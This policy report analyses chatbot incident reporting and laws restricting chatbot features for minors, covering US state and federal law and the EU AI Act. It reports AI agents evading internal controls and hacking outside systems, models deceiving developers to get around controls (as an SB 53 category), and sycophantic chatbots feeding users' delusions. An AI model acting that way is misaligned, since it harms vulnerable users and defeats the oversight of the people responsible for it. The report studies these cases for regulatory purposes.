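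OpenAI also chose when to release the figures, and it put them in the same post as the good news about its October update. It still deserves some credit for publishing them, because they led to headlines such as TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). A rival could have avoided such headlines by keeping its own figures private.

Developers have also disclosed quite different failures. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), mentions two from 2026. OpenAI said its AI agents had got past internal controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Anthropic reported that some Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. These victims could investigate and go public themselves. Someone in a delusional spiral may not realise that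 anything has gone wrong, so the developer is under less pressure to disclose the harm first.

### Databases built from news stories

Shared databases don't depend on the developer's consent. Members of the public submit news stories and other documents to the AI Incident Database, and editors check them and group those about the same event. The OECD's monitor uses software to search the news and sort articles into incidents. Automation lets the monitor cover far more stories, and the monitor supplied about 64% of the response labels in the survey by Popchanovska and colleagues. Human editors are more likely to notice when an article reports an allegation rather than a finding.

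A case normally has to become public before it can enter the database. Psychological harm is particularly likely to stay private, because hospitals keep records confidential, families may fear stigma, and a person who still believes a delusion has no reason to complain. Cases that lead to a lawsuit or involve a famous product are much more likely to be included.

The databases are therefore useful for learning what kinds of harm people have reported, but unreliable for measuring trends. Suppose newspapers covered 1% of cases one year and 2% the next. The number of entries would double even if the number of people harmed had not changed. The databases' operators also have no power to obtain chat logs, so readers can't use an entry to settle a dispute about what the chatbot wrote.

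### What the law requires

The United States had no general federal duty to report AI incidents as of September 2026, according to Merken and Scarcella. Some narrower duties apply to AI companies and other firms alike. A company listed on a stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires companies to tell people when certain personal data leaks. Neither duty applies when a chatbot feeds a user's delusion. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, can act against a company that misrepresents its product's safety, but that power doesn't create a routine duty to report. A bill in Congress would require reports of dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight, which is a different kind of behaviour from flattering a user into psychosis.

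State and European rules go further.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for the 24-hour report | Reports are confidential. Anonymised annual summary from January 2027 |
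| California SB 243 | None. Operators report a yearly total of crisis referrals | Every year from 1 July 2027 | State Office of Suicide Prevention | The office posts the data online |
| Oregon SB 1546 | None. Yearly total of crisis referrals | 31 December each year, under a law in force from January 2027 | The public | Operator's report on a public website |
| Washington HB 2225 | None. Yearly total of crisis referrals | No date set, under a law in force from January 2027 | The public | Operator's website and app |
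| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident linked to a high-risk system | 15 days, 10 for a death, or 2 for a widespread infringement or major infrastructure failure | A national authority or the AI Office | No general duty to publish reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | AI Office | No general duty to publish reports |

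### Why California's frontier law misses psychological harm

The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury
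- harm results from a "catastrophic risk"
- the developer loses control of the model, causing death or bodily injury
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act like murder, assault, extortion or theft. Hundreds of delusional spirals would not normally meet that definition, because each is a separate incident.

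The third category has no minimum number of victims, but a company that wanted to avoid reporting would still have a good argument that it doesn't apply, even after a death. "Bodily injury" ordinarily means physical injury, and a chatbot that flatters people because its training rewarded flattery is hard to describe as out of control. The deception category doesn't cover delusional spirals, because it applies only when the model deceives its developer, and in a spiral the model misleads the user.

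The law was written for other dangers, so this isn't a drafting mistake. It also excludes many near misses because amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Members of the public can submit reports, but the Office of Emergency Services only has to review those from developers. Outsiders can't obtain the reports under California's public records law, although the state may pass them to other authorities.

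### What a count of crisis referrals reveals

The chatbot laws in California, Oregon and Washington directly address suicide and self-harm. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to report how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. Operators must also describe their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts and for controlling what their chatbots say about such thoughts.

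A count is easy to produce and reveals little about any one person, but it is hard to interpret. A high number could mean that many users were in distress, that the operator's detector was sensitive or that the product was popular. The operator doesn't have to report how many users it has, what the chatbot wrote before the referral or whether anyone sought help. The law requires the operator to measure suicidal thoughts by evidence-based methods, but it limits the report to the listed items, so the report can't include the results.

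An earlier version would have given the state more information. According to a California Legislature analysis, it would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. From the second number, the state could have learned about the product's behaviour as well as its users. That version also required independent audits, which also appear in SB 1119, a later California measure.

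The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires a similar count and a description of the operator's procedures. An earlier draft would have sent the report to the state health authority, but the legislature changed this to a public website. The public can see the data without waiting for an agency, though no official automatically receives or checks it. Washington also requires operators to publish the number of referrals. Its law requires them to look for signs of eating disorders as well, so its totals may not match those from other states.

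Companies will also have to report on general assistants that meet these laws' definitions. Oregon's definition is the narrowest of the three, as Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, so a company could have to publish a count for the same assistant in Washington but not in Oregon.

### Europe's two reporting duties

The AI Act has separate duties for high-risk systems and for the models on which many systems run. Both use the term "serious incident", which covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health. The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) also lists serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

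Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended act, sets out the reporting procedure in Article 73, which covers high-risk systems. The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or the organisation using the system learns of the incident. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link, and within 10 days. The first report can be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before making any change to the system during the investigation that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. A developer could still roll back a dangerous chatbot, but it should keep the faulty version and its logs.

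Most chatbots fall outside Article 73 because they are not high-risk systems under the act. High-risk systems are those that serve listed purposes, such as screening job applicants, or form part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Ordinary conversation and companionship are not on the list. Even for systems that qualify, the duty probably has no practical effect yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the classification rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It did not postpone Article 73, but it is hard to say which systems the article covers until the classification rules apply. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems on the market by 2 December 2027 will come under the rules for listed purposes only if the provider substantially modifies them.

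Article 55 is more relevant to a general assistant. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not address this duty. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

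That code is an optional way for companies to comply. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must look for incidents in news stories, research and incident databases, and give users and other companies a way to report them. A report has to describe the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the root cause and any corrective action. The company updates the report every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then files a final report within 60 days. Reasonable suspicion is enough to trigger a report. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists serious harm to a person's health among the incidents the code covers.

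### One case under each set of rules

In a hypothetical case, a 42-year-old surveyor with no history of mental illness spends five weeks discussing a theory of gravity with a general-purpose chatbot, which keeps telling him he has made a historic discovery. He stops sleeping, leaves his job and spends three weeks in a psychiatric hospital. He never mentions suicide or self-harm. On 1 March 2027, his sister sends the developer the transcript and a letter from his doctor, who thinks the chatbot contributed.

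If he lives in the United States, no general federal rule requires anyone to report his case. California's SB 53 doesn't either, because he suffered no bodily injury and nobody lost control of the model. The chatbot laws in California, Oregon and Washington require only a count of crisis referrals. The assistant never gave him a referral, so his five weeks of conversation aren't included in any official total.

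If he had mentioned suicide and received a helpline number, his state's count of such referrals would have risen by one, assuming the law there covered the assistant. In California and Oregon, the figure for 2027 would appear in a report due in 2028. The figure would be the same whether the assistant then urged him to see a doctor or went back to praising his theory.

If he lives in France, Article 73 doesn't apply, because the assistant isn't a high-risk system and the classification rules aren't yet in force. Article 55 probably applies if the developer's model is capable enough to count as posing systemic risk. A psychiatric admission is very likely serious harm to health, and the transcript and the doctor's letter give the company reason to suspect a link to the assistant. If the company follows the code, it should report to the AI Office by 16 March and send its first update four weeks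 later. The definition includes indirect causes, and the company doesn't need proof before it reports. This answers the objections it might raise that the assistant had not malfunctioned or that the man would have become ill anyway.

The outcome depends heavily on the sister's email. Without it, the developer might have had five weeks of alarming chats but not known that its user was in hospital. If he had used a companion app built on another company's model, she would probably have written to the app's maker, while the duty under Article 55 would belong to the model's developer. The code's reporting channels are supposed to get her report to that developer, but only if the app's maker uses them.

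### What compulsory reporting could achieve

The best argument for compulsory reporting is that the evidence can be scattered among different people. A psychiatrist sees one unusual patient, a family reads one transcript and a developer receives one complaint, so none of them has much reason to suspect a pattern. The Human Line Project began collecting accounts of spirals in March 2025, about seven months before OpenAI published its estimate for psychosis and mania. A regulator with access to developers' complaint files might have recognised the problem sooner, though nobody can know how many useful complaints those files contained.

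Popchanovska and colleagues describe a model of accidents, developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, that supports this argument. In the model, regulators constrain companies and companies constrain their products, while information about failures passes back up to companies and regulators. Accidents become more likely when that information is missing, wrong or late, and voluntary disclosure lets companies decide what regulators learn.

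Even a small number of reports can help, as a case from medicine shows. American regulators approved RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine, in August 1998. By July 1999, the national reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception, a dangerous bowel obstruction, in vaccinated infants. Health officials did not yet have proof that the vaccine was the cause, but they recommended suspending use of the vaccine that month, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Later studies confirmed the link and put the risk at roughly one case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, which would have been difficult for any single doctor to notice.

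Harm is harder to attribute to a chatbot than to a vaccine. Intussusception has a clear diagnosis and usually appeared within two weeks of the dose. A delusional spiral develops over weeks of use, and heavy use can be a symptom of mania as well as a cause. But chat logs give developers a far more detailed record of exposure than anything a vaccine maker has.

Compulsory reporting would also reduce selective publication. Companies could no longer release statistics only when they had good news to go with them, and a candid company would not be the only one to get bad headlines. Common definitions would let outsiders compare products, which is rarely possible with voluntary figures, even honest ones, because each company chooses its own categories.

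### Objections, and what medicine suggests about them

A report can prompt useful action before anyone has shown what caused the harm, but acting on a mistaken suspicion can itself do harm. After the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, it received many reports of serious bleeding. The FDA checked insurance and administrative data and found in 2012 that new users of dabigatran did not appear to bleed more often than new users of warfarin, the older alternative. Its larger study of older patients, in 2014, found more bleeding in the gut with dabigatran but fewer strokes and deaths. Doctors had probably been quicker to report problems with a new drug than familiar problems with an old one.

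Chatbot reports would have the same weakness, especially after a wave of publicity. The answer is to treat them as reasons to investigate and to avoid ranking companies by the number of reports. Waiting for proof of causation would defeat the purpose, since investigators often need many reports to establish it.

Compulsory reporting also does little about cases the company never hears of. Drug companies must pass on serious reactions they learn about, but doctors and patients often don't tell anyone. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of under-reporting in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. For specific serious or severe reactions, the figure was still 85%. Chatbot companies should therefore be required to provide a complaints channel for relatives and doctors, who should also be able to report directly to a regulator.

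Too many reports could be as unhelpful as too few. If developers had to file one for every user who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, OpenAI would file about 560,000 a week for ChatGPT alone, or 29 million a year. The FDA's database for medicines receives roughly 2 million a year. A workable rule would require a report when there is a serious outcome, such as a hospital admission or death, and a reasonable suspicion that the chatbot contributed. Possible signs of distress are better reported as aggregate statistics.

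Reporting incidents raises a more serious privacy problem for chatbots than for most medicines. A transcript of a delusional spiral may contain the user's medical history, sexual fears and accusations against relatives, and removing the name wouldn't always hide who wrote it. The man in the hypothetical case did not agree to his sister's email. Drug companies use codes in place of patients' names in their reports to the FDA, and chatbot companies could do the same and summarise the conversation. A regulator should need a specific reason to see the full transcript. Someone at the company would still have to read it, which some users will reasonably dislike.

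Companies also worry that an honest report will help someone sue them, because it could show that they knew about a fault before it hurt the next user. American rules on medical devices address part of this concern by stating that a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused the harm, and a chatbot law could do the same. Banning all use of the reports in court would go too far, because a company that received 50 similar complaints and did nothing should have to answer for it. In the United States, companies might also object that compulsory reporting is compelled speech, as they could with warnings.

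Confidentiality might make companies more candid, but it also keeps information from people who could use it. In 2019, Kaiser Health News revealed that the FDA had let makers of some medical devices file reports in a database that doctors could not see. The database had received at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016. For surgical staplers, companies had publicly reported 84 injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while the hidden database had nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions. The FDA ended the programme and published the old data. California's SB 53 and the European rules carry a similar risk unless regulators publish enough about each product for outsiders to use.

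Finally, reporting can punish the companies that look hardest for problems. In a hypothetical example, two companies each have 1 million users, including 1,000 in a suicidal crisis.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Users in crisis whom it detects | 90%, or 900 | 40%, or 400 |
| Other users it wrongly flags | 0.5%, or 4,995 | 0.05%, or about 500 |
| Total crisis referrals | 5,895 | about 900 |

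If each flagged user gets one referral, Company A reports more than six times as many referrals as Company B. Company A has no more users in crisis, but it helps more than twice as many. A company worried about its reputation could lower its count by making its detector worse. The counts in California, Oregon and Washington all have this flaw.

A law could largely fix the problem by making companies publish their number of users and their detector's measured error rates as well. Anyone could then estimate the true number of users in crisis as

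(total flagged − false-alarm rate × users) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

For Company A, that is (5,895 − 5,000) ÷ (0.9 − 0.005) = 1,000, and Company B's figures give almost exactly the same answer. But the estimate is sensitive to errors. If Company A's false-alarm rate were 0.45% instead of 0.5%, the result would be about 1,560. An independent body would therefore need to test every company's detector on the same conversations, including enough harmless ones to measure the false-alarm rate precisely.

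## Laws that restrict chatbot features and access

In the United States, states make most of the rules on how chatbots may treat users. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states by November. The first state laws, from 2025, focused on telling users they were talking to an AI and on help for suicidal users. The group's *The Chatbot Moment* describes a later shift towards rules on how companies design their products, particularly for children. The newer laws differ mainly in who bears the risk when a chatbot misbehaves despite the company's precautions.

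### Four legal designs

The mildest type of law requires a crisis protocol, a procedure for detecting signs of suicide or self-harm in a chat and directing the user to help. New York's 2025 law, in force since 5 November, requires one for any AI companion. Companies that violate it face penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. California's SB 243 imposed a similar requirement from 1 January 2026. It was the first of these laws to include protections specifically for young people, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

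All twelve state companion chatbot laws that Tobey and colleagues reviewed in September 2026 require a crisis protocol. Several extend it to violence, eating disorders or severe emotional crises. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require a plan for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. In Oregon, the company must use clinical best practice to decide what the chatbot does when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a helpline number. This improves on laws that require only a referral, which allow the chatbot to give the same number repeatedly.

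A crisis protocol takes effect only when the software detects a crisis, so it does not protect teenagers who depend on a chatbot or people in delusional spirals if they never mention suicide or self-harm.

Most of the twelve laws therefore also require companies to take reasonable measures to protect minors. These generally include blocking sexually explicit content, providing parental controls, and preventing the chatbot from offering rewards for longer use or discouraging a child from seeking help from adults. A company can comply even if its chatbot sometimes fails, as long as its precautions were reasonable. The standard can also rise as technology improves. But companies won't know exactly what counts as reasonable until regulators or courts decide. Colorado's attorney general published proposed rules on 11 August 2026, and more states may have to do the same.

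Connecticut's law is stricter. The law, which Tobey and colleagues say takes effect in 2027, forbids companies from offering minors a companion bot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Compliance therefore depends on what the product could do rather than on what the company did. Because language models are hard to predict and users can often get them to break their rules, a cautious lawyer might conclude that almost any bot is capable of almost all of the prohibited interactions. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill with a similar test because he feared that it could lead to a total ban on minors' use of these products.

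New York's second law, S9051B, lists twelve features that companies may not provide to minors. A hypothetical case shows how the four designs differ. A 15-year-old, whose age the company knows, tells a chatbot that nobody else understands her. The chatbot replies that it feels the same about her and that she doesn't need to tell her mother about their talks.

| Design | Example | In force from | How the law would treat the reply |
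|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis protocol | New York's 2025 law, California's SB 243 | November 2025, January 2026 | The protocol doesn't apply, because she has not mentioned suicide or self-harm |
| Reasonable measures | Oregon, Washington and most other state companion laws | Mostly 2027 | The company breaks the law only if it failed to take sensible precautions against such replies |
| Foreseeable capability | Connecticut | 2027 | If the reply is of a listed kind, the company breaks the law by offering her a bot that could foreseeably produce it |
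| Forbidden features | New York's S9051B | 1 January 2027 | The reply itself shows three forbidden features: claiming emotions, implying a relationship and encouraging secrecy |

Few laws exclude children altogether. New York's legislature, however, passed a five-year moratorium on children's toys that contain AI, during which a task force will study how the toys affect development, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*.

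### New York's twelve forbidden features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that she shared a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide, and said a chatbot had encouraged him. No court has established that claim. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, reports that more than 20 organisations and 300 mental health practitioners in the state had backed the bill.

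The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) covers much more than companion apps. It defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system that people can talk or write to in ordinary language and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, which includes ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The law exempts customer service bots and tools for research, efficiency or technical help, but only if they can't respond on other subjects, so general assistants don't qualify for these exemptions. It also exempts systems that businesses use internally.

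The table lists the twelve features, with hypothetical examples of what each might include.

| Forbidden feature | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is a person or character who is human, alive or has human emotions | Playing Abraham Lincoln in a history lesson |
| Implying a personal or professional relationship, or the role of an authority figure | "As your coach, I expect more from you" |
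| Presenting personal opinions or emotional appeals, even when the user asks for them | "I like your second poem best" |
| Flattery or sycophancy | "What a brilliant question!" |
| Unprompted questions or comments about the user's emotions | Asking a student whether her essay on grief reflects her own life |
| Using personal or health information from over 12 hours ago or from an earlier session | Recalling that the user has dyslexia |
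| Deceiving minors about being mechanical and not sentient | Claiming to have lain awake worrying about the user |
| Any other feature that simulates a relationship or deceives minors, if the attorney general adds it by regulation | None yet |
| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Praising an extreme diet |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help | "Your parents wouldn't understand" |
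| Putting engagement ahead of the product's safety guardrails | Prolonging a chat instead of showing a helpline |
| Sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material | Explicit roleplay |

Few people would defend the last four. Others, such as the ban on personal opinions, include replies that most parents would find harmless.

The January 2026 version of the bill, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, would have banned chatbots from using "I" and "me", but it would have banned flattery only when the chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety. The legislature later dropped the pronoun rule, which would have made conversation very stilted, and broadened the flattery rule.

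The final law doesn't define flattery or sycophancy. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) repeats one of the forum's examples, a chatbot that tells a child it is proud of her for sharing something. OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed about which replies were desirable, so judges and companies probably will too.

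Other legislators have written narrower rules. Washington's law targets excessive praise that a company designs to build attachment or prolong use. A California State Assembly committee analysis includes a definition of "sycophantic" that depends on the chatbot's main purpose in validating the user. Purpose is hard to prove when training produced the flattery by accident, as it did with GPT-4o. But New York could have limited its rule to praise that misleads a child or encourages dependence and still covered most of the danger.

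The vagueness matters more because the law applies to anything that a chatbot's features generate "at any point" during an interaction. The Future of Privacy Forum has asked whether one unexpected reply could make a company liable, according to Brinsa. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Suppose 100,000 New York teenagers each receive 20 replies a day from one chatbot, and 99.9% of those replies contain nothing forbidden. The remaining 0.1% would be 2,000 replies a day. If a court treated each one as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be

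2,000 × $25,000 = $50 million a day.

An attorney general is unlikely to seek that much, and the law doesn't specify how to count violations. But a company with a 0.1% failure rate would probably satisfy a "reasonable measures" law, while in New York the same company would depend on the attorney general's restraint.

The rule on memory restricts using sensitive information about a minor's health, not storing it, although Hochul said that chatbots could no longer "keep" it. The restriction could have some harmful effects. In another of the forum's examples, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar with peanuts. The chatbot might not be allowed to use what it knows about her allergy to warn her.

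The same rule may interfere with suicide prevention. OpenAI's safety summaries rely on signs that emerge over time, but S9051B appears to prohibit a chatbot from using a comment that a teenager made last week about her mental health, because the text has no exception for safety. The ban on unprompted emotional questions may also prevent a chatbot from checking on someone who has only hinted at despair. New York's 2025 law still requires a crisis protocol, and the new law expressly leaves that requirement in place. The attorney general could clarify in regulations that safety checks are lawful, and should do so before January.

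### What happens before a user's age is known

S9051B restricts the chatbot for every user in New York, including adults, until the company has used an approved method to determine that the user isn't a minor. Until the state's detailed rules on age assurance take effect, a company can accept a user's word that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult. The company must offer more than one method, including at least one that doesn't require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must generally delete the data immediately after the check.

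The law also defines a "covered minor" as someone the company actually knows to be under 18. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, which opposed an earlier version, objected that this conflicts with the requirement to check everyone. The two provisions are easier to reconcile than the council suggests, because the company must properly check a user's age before providing the forbidden features, and the actual-knowledge rule then protects it if a check made in good faith gets the age wrong.

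Under that protection, about one teenager in eight could lawfully receive the adult version if the state accepted a method as inaccurate as ChatGPT's age prediction reportedly was.

A company can also avoid age checks by giving everyone the restricted version. That might suit a homework app, but a general assistant would be much less useful if it couldn't remember an adult's illness from one day to the next.

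### Bans on chatbots posing as therapists

Some laws restrict what a chatbot may claim to be, whatever the user's age. Several companion chatbot laws bar companies from presenting a chatbot as a mental health professional. Colorado's also covers false claims that a chatbot is another kind of health care provider, a dietitian or a lawyer. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight further state laws that deal only with mental health chatbots, in Nevada, Utah, Illinois, Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont.

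The eight laws work in different ways, though people often describe them all as bans. Nevada's law forbids companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care. Illinois goes further and reserves therapy for licensed professionals, who may use AI for administrative work but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. Utah permits mental health chatbots under conditions, including limits on advertising and on sharing users' chats.

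A ban on false credentials is among the easiest restrictions to justify, because a false claim to hold a licence does not benefit anyone who believes it. 404 Media found "therapy" characters on Instagram that gave made-up licence numbers, and a user cannot tell from the conversation that the numbers are fake.

A rule against chatbots claiming to be therapists does little in the more common situation, where someone tells a general assistant about her trauma every night and it never makes that claim. New York's S9051B partly covers this for minors by forbidding a chatbot to imply a professional relationship. Connecticut's law forbids companies to offer minors a companion bot that could foreseeably offer mental health services, with narrow exceptions. In February 2026, a New York Senate committee approved a separate bill, S7263, against AI that impersonates licensed professionals, according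 to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* (2026).

Banning therapy by chatbots, as Illinois does, has a greater drawback because it can block products that help people. In a randomised trial of 210 adults, published by Dartmouth College researchers in 2025, a chatbot built for therapy reduced symptoms of depression more than being on a waiting list did. Staff supervised that chatbot closely, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary assistants. It is still a good reason to license products that pass such tests, as regulators do with medicines, rather than ban them all.

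### How definitions and exemptions decide which products are caught

Laws on companion chatbots apply only to products that fit their definitions. New York's 2025 definition includes asking unprompted questions about feelings, so a company might be able to avoid the law by removing those questions, even if people remained just as attached to the product. California's SB 243 covers chatbots capable of "meeting a user's social needs" by showing human-like features, but doesn't define those terms, as Knobbe Martens' *State Spotlight* notes. This definition is harder to avoid, but companies also can't easily predict whether it covers an assistant that someone uses mostly for spreadsheets.

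All of the twelve state laws except Hawaii's exempt chatbots for business uses or narrow functions, such as a character in a video game. Most of these exemptions are sensible, since people are unlikely to form a close friendship with a bot that tracks parcels, for example.

A more controversial exemption appeared in early 2026. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, an investigation from March, compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six resembled the law that Oregon had just passed, with changes that helped companies:

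- Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots inside another service, which could have excluded popular products from Meta and Google.
- The bills limited how victims could take companies to court, and the most restrictive left enforcement to the attorney general alone.
- The extra rules for children applied only if the company had a high degree of certainty about a user's age. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty", and Arizona's covered only account holders who were minors.

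Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Marjorie Connolly of The Tech Oversight Project accused technology lobbyists of supplying complete bills and using other groups to make them appear to have local support. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that includes Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". The bills' similar wording suggests that somebody coordinated them but doesn't prove that Google wrote them. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the company's role.

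*2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) records that by August, governors had signed the bills in Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii and Idaho, while Arizona's governor had vetoed that state's bill. Nebraska passed companion rules through a different bill. Hawaii's final law has no exceptions for narrow uses, so it probably dropped the exemption for chatbots inside other services.

The dispute over what a company must know about a user's age has no easy solution. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, calls the certainty requirements a "technical loophole" because a company could ignore strong signs that a user is a child. Bagchi argues that even Hawaii's wording could force companies to verify ages or collect more data. Both are probably right, because a company responsible only for children it has identified has a reason not to look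 for them, and looking for them requires analysing adults as well.

Most of the twelve laws apply when a company knows or has reason to know that a user is a minor. Colorado requires companies to make commercially reasonable efforts to estimate ages. Georgia requires this only where it is proportionate to the risk that users will reach features that could produce sexually explicit content. This compromise is reasonable for explicit material but less helpful for emotional dependence, which can develop without such material.

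### Congress and the attempt to override state laws

Three federal proposals had made progress by August 2026. The KIDS Act, a package on children's online safety, would require parental controls for AI chatbots and other products. The House of Representatives passed it 267 to 117 on 29 June, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). The CHATBOT Act, from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would require companies to offer "family accounts" that let parents control their children's use, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). Senator Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act had also passed a committee.

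The House and Senate disagree about how strict to be. The House bill requires platforms to have "reasonable policies" against certain harms to children. A competing Senate bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, would give social media platforms a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced four proposals on addictive design and chatbots in August, and that several senators called the House package "toothless". The GUARD Act, another Senate bill from October 2025, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors.

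The other federal question is pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal those laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI.

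That June, the White House offered to support the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification and a law against unauthorised digital replicas if Congress blocked state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). Free-speech groups objected. Whether the trade would be good for children depends on the federal standard. If Congress required only parental controls and overrode the states' other requirements, children whose parents don't use the controls would lose most of their state protections.

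Other plans would leave state laws on companion chatbots largely intact. The House changed the KIDS Act to allow stricter state rules, and Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated the change, called the bill "a floor, not the ceiling". The draft Great American AI Act, which two House members published in June, would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). S9051B regulates whoever provides a chatbot to the public, so it looks like a deployment law. A company could argue that a ban on flattery regulates development because compliance requires retraining the model, but the company could also comply by using filters or offering a separate product.

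By the end of October 2026, Congress had passed neither a chatbot law nor a general override of state laws, so state laws remain in force unless a court blocks them. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

### Rules in other countries

With the main exception of China, regulators abroad have relied more on existing laws about online safety, data and manipulation than on laws written for companion chatbots.

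| Place | Main approach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The AI Act has banned harmful manipulation, and exploitation of people's age or disability, since February 2025 | A regulator has to link the practice to significant harm, actual or likely |
| United Kingdom | The Online Safety Act regulates services where users share content, search engines and pornography providers | Some private chats between one person and a bot fall outside it |
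| China | A draft of December 2025 included human intervention in suicidal crises, guardians' consent for minors' companions and a reminder after two hours of use | Companies would have to monitor users' emotions closely |
| Australia | Industry codes in force since March 2026 require companies to protect children from sexual content and from material that encourages self-harm or disordered eating | The codes mostly concern content, so they do less about attachment |

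The European ban carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, but it covers only serious manipulation. A company could dispute whether flattery that arose by accident in training qualifies. In November 2025, the European Parliament passed a nonbinding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents consent.

Regulators have sometimes acted more quickly under data protection law. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika, a companion app, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to children. The authority fined the app's maker €5 million in 2025. Such an order can remove a product within days, but privacy law is an indirect way to deal with a chatbot that makes people dependent.

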